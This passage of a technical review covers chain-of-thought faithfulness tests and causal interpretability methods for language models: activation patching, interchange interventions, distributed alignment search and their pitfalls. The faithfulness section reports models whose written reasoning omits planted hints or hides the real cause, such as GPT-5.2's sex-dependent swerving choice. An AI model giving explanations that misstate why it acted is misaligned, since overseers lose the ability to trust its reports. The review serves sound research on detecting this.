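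Simple miscalculation could produce a drop of that size. A model that always used its notes, but made a random mistake in applying the rule 30% of the time, would pass the first check in 70% of cases and both checks in 49%. It's better to compare the two checks directly. These are the averages over the 12 models:

| Task | Answer follows from the model's own notes | Answer follows from the edited notes |
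|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Claim checking | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Table checking | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Program output | 0.46 | 0.30 |

In chemistry grading, the models followed the edited notes almost as well as their own, and in table checking they followed the edited notes better than their own. The program task gives the clearest evidence that models ignored the edits. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave the output implied by its own notes in 74% of cases, but the output implied by the edited notes in only 17%. It can apparently work out the result from the program itself, so it hardly needs the notes.

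Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. Editing a note about a program makes the note false, and a model that goes back to the program will give the correct output. But a teacher who overrides one item in a grading list expects the grade to change. Somov and colleagues told two models that somebody might have altered the notes and that the notes should take priority. This helped Qwen3-8B with chemistry grading but made Llama-3.1-8B worse at it.

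They also found that models followed edits that introduced a mistake more often than edits that corrected one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only cases where the model had made a mistake could be corrected, and those were probably harder. If the difference holds for equally hard cases, it would be worrying for anyone who hopes to improve answers by correcting the reasoning.

In another test, the models had to pass their notes to a program that applied the rule for them. The drop between the two checks shrank to less than three percentage points in most cases. The researchers take this to mean that the models had struggled to apply the rule in most tasks and had been bypassing their notes in the program task. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because the external program makes the answer depend on whatever notes it receives, and the model only has to copy them. It does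 show a practical way to ensure that edits to the notes affect the answer.

### Does the reasoning name the real cause?

A model can pass all these tests even if its written reasoning leaves out what led it to its answer. Bao and colleagues keep the reasoning fixed while they add a hint, so their procedure doesn't detect a hint that works by changing the reasoning. In the older hint tests, which cover this case, an analyst asks the same question with and without a hint and lets the model write new reasoning each time. If the answer switches to the suggested one and the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning isn't a faithful explanation.

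Models have often failed this test. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier evaluations in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, acknowledging the hint 25% of the time. In *Why Models Know But Don’t Say*, Young (2026) gave misleading hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models and compared their thinking with the answers they showed the user, since a model may mention a hint in one and omit it from the other.

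Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that such tests work only if the hint changes the answer, which happens less and less as models improve. They propose asking whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do next. A model might assess whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would conclude about another real patient whose record differs in one or two respects. It guesses once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

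gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, accuracy has risen by 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, a gain of 33%.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. The researchers report reaching the same conclusion when they used the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

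Most of this benefit doesn't require self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer, the gains were still 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the best models' own explanations. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making that outsiders lack, but the difference is small compared with the gain from any sensible explanation.

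The results also don't show that the explanations produced the answers. The researchers varied whether the model explained itself before or after answering, and an explanation written afterwards can't have affected the answer. If the same inclination leads to both the explanation and the answer (a common-cause structure), the explanation could still be a good guide to the model's behaviour. The positive findings are therefore compatible with editing studies in which the reasoning had little effect on the answer.

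Between 6% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The sex of the pedestrians had affected the decision, but the explanation didn't mention it. Each model answered each question only once, so chance could explain a single reversal, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

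The average gain varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas like this one to 43% for predicting diabetes, so a model that explains its medical judgments well may not explain its ethical ones well.

Hints and paired records both require the analyst to decide in advance what might have influenced the answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) start from unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and look for its cause. An AI agent proposes explanations, edits the prompt to test each one, and measures how often the behaviour occurs in 30 new responses. In one conversation, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function that returns random numbers. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in 1 of 30. Gemma had relied on the names,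 which usually indicate a range, instead of following the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that success on questions with planted hints may not carry over to questions without them. They cite Hase and Potts's method for training models to explain themselves, which brought an improvement of 35 percentage points on questions with hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. When they applied their own procedure to reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even with the chain of thought available. In some of these cases, the chain of thought was unfaithful although nobody had planted a hint.

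## Tracing the effect through the network's internal parts

Editing a prompt or a chain of thought can show that a feature affects a model's answer, but not which parts of the network carry the effect. An analyst has to intervene on the network's activations to identify those parts.

Neural networks are unusual to study causally because an analyst who has a language model's weights knows every equation, can read every activation, and can set any activation to an exact value and run the model again. Epidemiologists, by comparison, don't know the equations that connect a drug to a recovery. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) remark in *Causal Abstraction* that in this sense people already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. But those facts describe billions of multiplications and additions, not concepts such as a festival or a nurse, so the difficulty is to find variables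 inside the network that mean something to a person.

Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token and update it layer by layer. In every layer, components called attention heads add information from other tokens to the list, then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's list separately and adds its result. Researchers often call each number in the list a neuron. One neuron often helps to represent several concepts, so examining neurons one at a time rarely shows what the network has computed.

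### Mediation analysis of gender bias

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats the parts of GPT-2 as mediators between a prompt and the next word. For a stereotypically female profession, the outcome y is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she".

1. Run the model on "The nurse said that". It gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y is 0.14.
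2. Change "nurse" to "man" and run it again. The probabilities are now 31.5% and 2.4%, so y is 13.1.
3. Compute the total effect, 13.1/0.14 − 1, which is about 92.6.
4. Go back to "nurse", but set one neuron to the value it had for "man". The relative change in y is the neuron's indirect effect.
5. Use "man", but hold the neuron at the value it had for "nurse". The relative change in y, again compared with step 1, is the direct effect, which bypasses the neuron.

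These are Pearl's definitions, except that Vig and colleagues divide each change by the original y, because y varies greatly between prompts. They combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. The average total effect ranged from 97 to 225 across five trained versions of GPT-2 but was 0.12 for a version with random weights, so the effect comes from training.

Not all of the total effect is bias. A model with no stereotypes about nurses would have a ratio of 1 for "nurse", but it should still give "he" a higher probability than "she" after "man". If its ratio for "man" were also 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1. Some of the neurons that carry the effect may therefore be necessary for using pronouns correctly.

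In GPT2-small, setting about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of setting all of them. More than half of these neurons were in the first layer or in the word embeddings, the lists of numbers the network starts with. This is unsurprising, because replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" amounts to changing the word.

Setting all the neurons at once had an effect of 112, while the effects of setting them one at a time added up to 4.0. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons amplify each other. They report that their results hold for other measures too, but part of the gap may come from measuring effects as changes in a ratio. The softmax exponentiates scores, so a neuron that adds a fixed amount to the score of "he" multiplies the ratio by a fixed factor. If ten neurons each multiplied the ratio by 1.6, their separate effects of 0.6 would add up to 6,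 but their joint effect would be 1.6¹⁰ − 1, or about 109.

To study the attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", followed by either "was caring" or "was screaming". The intervention changes "she" to "he", and the mediator is the attention that a head pays from the pronoun to the earlier words. Changing ten of GPT2-small's 144 heads matched the effect of changing all 144. The heads' separate effects nearly added up to their joint effect, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the heads work independently. However, the total effect on these sentences was only 0.25 for this model, and small effects on a ratio scale nearly add up anyway.

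### Activation patching

Researchers now usually call the operation in steps 4 and 5 activation patching. They run the network on one input and replace some of its activations with those from a run on another. Copying a part's "man" activations into the "nurse" run shows whether that part is enough to change the answer, while copying its "nurse" activations into the "man" run shows how much of the change disappears without it.

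The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the pronoun's gender, patching one of them into the "nurse" run may change the answer completely, while withholding the same head's output in the "man" run changes nothing, because the other head still supplies the gender.

Neither test shows what information a part holds. A group of neurons could change "she" to "he" because it represents the person's sex or because it already represents the next word. To tell which, the analyst needs a hypothesis that predicts different outputs for different patches.

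### Predicting what a patched network will answer

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) derive such predictions from a simple causal model of the task. They illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. A person might compute S = a + b and then S + c. They hypothesize that the network does the same and stores S in a particular group of neurons.

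To test this, the analyst chooses a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and a source input, say (4, 5, 6). In the simple model, the source has S = 9. Inserting that value into the calculation for the base gives 9 + 3 = 12. The analyst then runs the network on the base, replaces the activations of the chosen neurons with those from the source, and checks whether the output is 12. This use of patching is called an interchange intervention. If the neurons held something else, the output would often be different:

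| What the neurons hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (8, 0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 13 |
| b | 9 | 4 |
| c | 9 | 7 |
| S = a + b | 12 | 11 |
| The final sum | 15 | 12 |

With the source (4, 5, 6), an output of 9 would not show which of the three numbers the neurons hold, whereas the source (8, 0, 4) distinguishes all six possibilities. A good test therefore uses many varied pairs.

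If the network's outputs match the predictions for every pair and every variable in the simple model, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network. Real networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (interventions that give the predicted output) / (all interventions tested)

A high IIA can be misleading when the answer is yes or no. The base and the source often have the same value for the variable. The simple model then predicts no change, so even neurons that have no effect on the answer pass the test. Geiger and colleagues therefore paid special attention to pairs for which the simple model predicts a different answer after the swap.

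One experiment compared interchange interventions with probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a variable from the activations, in a version of BERT trained to judge how one sentence relates to another. Probes could read the relation between the two sentences' object nouns, such as "book" and "chair", at nearly every location tested, but interchange interventions had the expected effect on the answer at only a few. A network can contain information that it doesn't use, so detecting "festival" in the activations with a probe doesn't show that the word affects the answer.

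### Learning where the network stores a variable

The adding example assumes that S has a group of neurons to itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this assumption can fail even in a network with two neurons. The network has to say whether two statements, p and q, are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes

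h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. It is always right. Now take the base p = 0, q = 1 and replace h₁ with its value for p = 1, q = 1. If h₁ stood for p, the answer would become yes. But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still no.

Each neuron holds a mixture of p and q because the neurons' axes are rotated by 20 degrees from those of p and q. The combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ recovers p, and 0.94h₂ − 0.34h₁ recovers q, apart from rounding. Swapping these combinations instead of the neurons gives the predicted answer every time.

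Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation for larger networks. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis.

1. Write a simple causal model, and choose a layer, a token and the number of dimensions to swap.
2. Collect pairs of base and source inputs, and use the simple model to predict the output after each swap.
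3. Rotate both sets of activations, copy the chosen dimensions from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish its computation.
4. Adjust the rotation to bring the outputs closer to the predictions. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Measure the IIA on new pairs.

In one experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to output "true" if two pairs of objects both match or both don't, and "false" if only one pair matches. The simple causal model of this task compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. A search over groups of neurons reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of only 0.60, while distributed alignment search (DAS) reached 1.00.

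Even a perfect score doesn't establish what a variable represents. In another experiment, BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, as when "taxi" becomes "car". DAS found a variable for whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. But this variable could be split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. At that point in the network, BERT had apparently only stored the two words and not yet computed how they were related. The same check on the matching task found no such split, so that network had computed whether the objects matched.

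### Four hypotheses about a larger model

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied an extended version of DAS to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. This version also learns how many dimensions to swap. The prompt asked Alpaca to say yes only if an amount of money lay between two bounds, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

The researchers wrote four simple models that all solve the task perfectly. They also measured the IIA with random rotations to see how high it would be without any learning.

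| What the simple model computes on the way | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two bounds as a single unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Suppose the bounds are $2 and $6 and the amount is $1, so the answer is no. The analyst replaces the variable for "above the lower bound" with its value from an input where the amount is high enough. The simple model now predicts yes, since $1 is below the upper bound. Alpaca's answers usually matched such predictions, which is good evidence that it compares the amount with each bound. The first two hypotheses are compatible, because the first just leaves out one of the comparisons.

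The rotations also worked on new prompts. Wu and colleagues trained one with the bounds $5.49 and $8.49, and it did equally well with $2.51 and $5.51. Others still worked when unrelated text came before the prompt, or when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". These checks matter because the method can find patterns in noise. In a network of the same size with random weights, it reached an IIA of up to 0.69, but the score fell to zero in the transfer tests.

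A low IIA is weaker evidence than a high one, because the search may have failed, the network may store the variable in a non-linear way that no rotation can isolate, or the right hypothesis may not be among those tested.

DAS also requires researchers to prepare a simple model that can be run and a list of suitable pairs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) reports that choosing the pairs carefully may matter less than researchers thought. On multiple-choice questions, a small Gemma model reached an IIA of 91.4% with a curated list based on 108 prompts, and 90.8% with pairs made by shuffling 383 prompts.

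### The task's variable against the shortcut

Interchange interventions directly test whether a network relies on a spurious feature. The analyst writes two simple models, one that uses the variable the task calls for and one that uses the shortcut, and checks which predicts the patched network's outputs.

For the festival reviews, the task model computes the opinion expressed by the rest of the wording and answers accordingly. The shortcut model answers "positive" whenever the word "festival" appears. After a swap, each model predicts an answer that depends only on the source review:

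| Source review | Task model predicts | Shortcut model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, with "festival" | Positive | Positive |
| Positive, without "festival" | Positive | Negative |
| Negative, with "festival" | Negative | Positive |
| Negative, without "festival" | Negative | Negative |

In the invented reviews, the word and the opinion agree 74% of the time. If a network relied entirely on the word, swapping the neurons that hold it would give the task model an IIA of 0.74 on randomly chosen pairs, which looks like decent support even though the task model would be completely wrong. On source reviews where the word and the opinion disagree, the task model would score 0 and the shortcut model 1. DAS also needs such reviews in its training pairs, because without them the training doesn't specify which of the two variables to find.

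Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They trained GPT-2 on a logic puzzle whose answer is "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true half the time. DAS found a location that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78, but it held something close to C alone. A location that held only C would score about 0.81, because C usually determines the answer.

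Li and colleagues discovered this by sorting the inputs into groups within which the swaps worked. "A and B" was nearly always false in one group and nearly always true in the other, and swaps between the groups often failed. So the researchers added "A and B" to the simple model as a separate variable, and DAS then found a near-perfect match for it elsewhere in the network. An analyst who gets a middling IIA for the task model can sort inputs the same way and check whether the failures are concentrated in cases where a suspected shortcut favors a different answer from the task model's.

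Many language models use both the variable relevant to the task and a shortcut. *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a language model that judges from a short biography whether somebody earns a six-figure salary. It answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, whatever their gender, but favours men in middling occupations such as accountancy. A simple causal model that included only occupation would correctly predict the results of most swaps between lawyers and painters. To detect that the language model also uses gender, the analyst has to swap the gender variable between a male and a female accountant and see whether the answer changes.

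That test requires someone to suspect gender beforehand. Goyal and colleagues propose a method for finding the relevant concepts without labels. It groups inputs by the model's behaviour and searches for directions in the activations where changing just one is enough to move an input from one group to another. In synthetic data with two known concepts, the directions it found had an average correlation of 0.91 to 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.60 to 0.81 for simpler methods. The method assumes that one change is enough, which nobody can check in a real model.

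Good controls can make patching more informative even without a full simple model. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) studied physics problems in which a distracting cue lowered a Qwen model's confidence. Intervening on a single attention head in layer 16 more than reversed the drop, with a recovery of 1.85 on a scale where 1 means full recovery, and accuracy on other problems stayed about the same. Random changes of the same size gave a recovery of only 0.02. Activations from problems that contained the cue but had stable confidence gave 0.59, so about a third of the effect wasn't specific to cue sensitivity. The overshoot suggests that the intervention does more than remove the cue's influence.

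### Grammar and political opinions

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, used patching to study the grammatical form of political statements, a feature that should rarely matter. They started with 239 statements, such as "Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry." They put these into the passive, moved part of the sentence to the front ("It is the vaccination certificate that..."), or replaced a verb with a phrase such as "make a request". Other versions reversed the meaning. Four models from the Gemma-3 and Qwen3 families rated their agreement with each version thirty times, on a scale from 1 to 7.

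The rewrites that kept the meaning typically shifted the smallest Gemma model's average rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points, depending on the construction, and the larger Gemma model's by 0.5 to 0.9 points. Two ratings of the same text typically differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points in the smaller model, so chance can't explain the shifts. Counting all the rewrites, including those that reversed the meaning, up to 27% of the smaller model's clear opinions ended up on the wrong side. For the larger model, it was at most 19%, partly because that model gave fewer clear opinions.

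Some of the shifts may be reasonable. "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request" suggests that they shouldn't be able to request anything else, so a careful reader might agree with it less. The passive is a cleaner test, and it shifted the smaller Gemma model's answers by about 1.1 points and the larger one's by 0.6.

To trace these shifts, Huang and colleagues ran a model on the rewritten statement and replaced activations at the last token of the prompt with those from the original. They measured how far this restored the original distribution of ratings:

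R = 1 − (distance from the original after patching) / (distance before patching)

The distance accounts for how far apart the ratings are, so moving probability from 6 to 2 counts more than moving it from 6 to 5. Replacing the whole output of a middle or late layer restored the original ratings best, while replacing only the contribution of the attention heads or the MLP restored them much less.

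The high scores in late layers are partly built into the method. The model computes its rating from the last layer's output at the last token, so replacing that output must restore the original rating completely. The layer where R starts to rise is more informative because it shows when the relevant information has reached the last token. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they found places where a patch is enough to restore the opinion, not where the shift begins.

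The patterns were similar for rewrites that preserved the meaning and those that reversed it. For the reversed statements, the researchers patched only cases where the model had correctly reversed its position. The same layers therefore carried both unwanted shifts and correct responses to a change of meaning, which suggests that they encode the model's position on the statement, regardless of what produced it.

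An interchange intervention with two statements could separate the model's opinion from the grammatical form. Suppose a model rates statement A at 6 in the active and 5 in the passive, and statement B at 3 in the active and 2 in the passive. The analyst runs the model on B in the active and inserts activations from A in the passive. If those activations hold the model's opinion, the rating should become 5. If they hold only the grammatical form, it should become 2.

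## Why several causal explanations can fit the same network

If a simple causal model predicts how a network answers after an analyst swaps some of its activations, a different causal model may predict those answers equally well. Anyone who claims that a classifier uses the opinion in a review, and not the word "festival", has to rule out such alternatives, which is hard even in tiny networks.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

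Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed in steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true, then whether only the second is, and to answer yes in either case.

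The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical step such as "and" or "or", and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations in all. Next they started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. Both algorithms fit with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, and there were 159 ways of placing them in the network.

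When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training one network on several logical functions at once lowered these numbers, but the decrease stopped at about four functions. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

These counts probably overstate the problem. Apart from the noise added in training, XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source inputs for telling explanations apart. Many of the circuits must also overlap heavily, since the network has only six hidden neurons. A language model can be tested on far more inputs, though it also has far more places where an explanation could fit by chance.

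Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to help us predict and control the network, and needn't be unique. Whether that is enough for spurious features depends on how the explanations differ. An auditor can use either explanation if they differ only in which neurons hold the reviewer's opinion, but needs to know which is right if only one includes "festival".

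### Why a sufficiently flexible map always works

An alignment map says which part of the activations stands for which variable of the simple model. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses rotations, which are linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm fits every network perfectly under five assumptions:

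1. The possible inputs can be numbered one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. The researchers prove that this holds with probability one for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that produces it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
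5. The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm as long as nobody intervenes.

The proof in effect constructs an enormous lookup table. Since every input produces its own pattern of activations, the map can recode the pattern so that each number in the new code identifies the entire input. Copying one of these numbers from a source input to a base input produces a mixed code, in which the copied number identifies the source and the others identify the base. Together they determine what the algorithm would answer after the swap. No ordinary input produces this mixed code, so the map can translate it back into any activations, and the proof uses ones that make the network give that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

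An algorithm with different intermediate variables would need a different translation. One always exists as long as the network keeps its inputs distinguishable and can produce each answer, because the translation itself can perform the rest of the computation.

### What happened when researchers trained such maps

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but training may not find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as maps and tested them on new examples.

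In one task, the model is given a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The researchers used language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. None of these models can do the task when their weights are random, yet the flexible maps still reached an IIA of 100% for all of them.

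They also repeated the matching task from the original DAS study, in which a small network compares two pairs of objects. In networks with random weights, the most flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. In trained networks, linear maps fitted the algorithm much better in the early layers than in the last one. Flexible maps fitted it almost perfectly in every layer, so they no longer showed where the network made the comparisons.

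The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object and does all the comparing in a single later step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A flexible map trained on only 1,000 examples reached 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it couldn't get past 55% even on its training data. The lookup table in the proof was apparently too big for the map to learn.

Simpler maps became sufficient as training went on. The largest Pythia model began to master the name task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before that point, while maps with one or two layers did so only later. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues can't formally justify the conclusion that the trained model stores the variable linearly, though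 they find it tempting.

### What this does to a claim about shortcuts

The theorem only concerns algorithms that give the same ordinary answers as the network. If a classifier is right about reviews in which "festival" and the opinion point in opposite directions, we can tell without looking at its activations that it doesn't go by the word alone. Many other explanations are still possible, such as that the classifier goes by the word unless the rest of the wording clearly contradicts it. With unrestricted maps, this algorithm and the one that uses only the opinion would both fit perfectly.

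The experiments are more worrying than the theorem because the untrained models violated the fifth assumption and still scored 100%. Every test included a swap, which gave the map a chance to supply the right answer itself. A flexible map might do the same for a classifier that relies only on "festival", making it look as if it used the opinion, if the classifier's activations still differ between reviews with different opinions. Source reviews in which the word and the opinion disagree therefore separate the task's variable from the shortcut only if something limits what the map can do.

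### Can a patch create the effect it appears to find?

Linear maps have problems of their own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching a combination of neurons can change an answer through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example takes a number x and outputs it unchanged, using three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

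output = 2h₂ + h₃

The number travels through h₃. The unit h₁ isn't connected to the output, and h₂ is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. An analyst patches the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The patch adds 2 to each, which raises their sum from 1 to the source's value of 5. Now h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 2, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patched direction had carried x. The difference between the inputs came from h₁, which has no effect on the output, but the patch changed the output through h₂, which is normally 0.

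The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2 on the name task. They used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that earlier work had judged unimportant for the task. They also found one in the residual stream, the model's running list of numbers for each token. They then measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

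| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| The direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part is what the layer's outgoing weights cancel, like h₁ in the small example. Removing it eliminated most of the effect in the MLP layer but little of it in the residual stream. In the first row, replacing the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer, so the direction had its effect only while the rest of the layer kept its old values.

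Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can reject a correct explanation. They apply it to h₃, which both sides accept as the unit that carries x. Part of the h₃ direction is also disconnected, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 does not change the output. They calculate that with this part removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

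The figure of 1.8 depends on not rescaling the direction after its disconnected part is removed. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a direction of length one, and rescaling to that length makes the output 5 again, so h₃ passes. But the misleading direction also passes, because the two directions are identical once their disconnected parts are removed. The test therefore can't tell the right explanation from the wrong one in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' distrust of the test, though their own calculation doesn't show this problem. An MLP layer in GPT-2 has 768 outputs rather than one, so two directions can still differ after their disconnected parts are removed, and the test may be able to tell them apart.

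Wu and colleagues also argue that switching 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, since DAS had reached an IIA of about 85% on demanding tests with the model Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They point out that several parts of a network often carry the same signal, so a part that halves the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. An analyst who measured average changes in preference might have published the MLP direction, which a high IIA requirement would have ruled out.

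Both sides agree that such effects occur. Wu and colleagues regard them as facts about how networks arrange information, and think a good method should discover them. This is reasonable if the aim is to control the model, since the patch works whichever pathway it uses. But an auditor who asks whether an applicant's gender influenced a particular decision wants to know what happened in the ordinary run, and a pathway that was inactive in that run can't have contributed.

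### How well the proposed remedies work

The most obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. The best evidence for it comes from another of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, in which the correct explanation was known. The task combines three comparisons, a, b and c, and two formulas give the same answers:

(a and b) or (b and c)

b and (a or c)

The researchers trained one network to compute its answers by the first formula and another by the second. With linear maps, the correct formula reached an IIA of about 1 in each network, while the wrong one reached only about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With flexible maps, both formulas scored almost perfectly in both networks.

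Linear maps can therefore identify the right algorithm when a network stores its variables in a simple way. Here, training ensured this by assigning each variable to particular neurons. Ordinary language models have no such guarantee, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found concepts encoded non-linearly. Using linear maps also doesn't solve the other problems, since the misleading direction in GPT-2 came from a linear map and the many explanations of the XOR network didn't even need a rotation.

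A second remedy is to test the map on new inputs, but the result depends on what is new about them. The 100% scores in untrained models came from new sentences with familiar names. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model, showing that it had memorised the training names. On the trained version, it still scored perfectly, and the linear map did reasonably well. But in the matching task, where the objects were random and almost never repeated, untrained networks still scored above 80%. In the experiment with two formulas, flexible maps also fitted the wrong formula on new inputs.

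Running the same search on an untrained network would have shown that the 100% scores were weak evidence of what training had produced. This comparison is crude, though, because a gap between trained and untrained networks can have causes unrelated to the algorithm. The two smallest Pythia models, for example, scored lower after training than before, perhaps because their activations had become harder for the map to use. A more informative control would be a network trained to use the rival explanation. If a classifier was deliberately trained to use only "festival" and a method still finds that it uses the reviewer's opinion, the method can't be trusted on other classifiers.

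Analysts can also report which inputs an explanation holds for. In the logic puzzle described earlier, Li and colleagues kept only the inputs that GPT-2 answered correctly. They patched pairs of these inputs in both directions and linked two inputs if both results matched the simple model. They then searched for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible links were present, and trained a classifier to predict from an input's features which group it belonged to. The classifier also worked on new inputs, so the division wasn't specific to the original sample.

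After finding the intermediate step "A and B", they repeated the procedure on it and found A as a separate variable. This gave them a full account of how GPT-2 computed "(A and B) or C", although "(A or C) and (B or C)" would have produced the same answers. The method could be abused, because anyone who selects inputs after seeing which patches succeed will get a high IIA. A score within a group of inputs means little unless the analyst reports the group's size and can predict in advance which inputs belong to it.

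*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts from a list of rival explanations. The program picks an intervention for which the explanations predict different results, discards those that predict the wrong one, and stops when no permitted intervention can separate the rest. The researchers tried it on networks that classify images of three handwritten digits, in which the ink's hue varied with the digit's size. The networks made no mistakes on new images of this kind. But when the researchers changed a single digit, the networks' answers didn't match the digits' shapes 26% of the time, the same rate that a rule based on hue would produce.

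The program needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to reach a conclusion about what a network was responding to. That conclusion is guaranteed only if the true explanation is on the list of candidate explanations. In some networks, the signal bypassed a unit that every listed explanation relied on, so the guarantee could be false with no sign that anything was wrong. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of the false guarantees about that unit. A list with only two candidates, the task and the shortcut, would be especially vulnerable to this kind of error.

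### A uniqueness result for blocks

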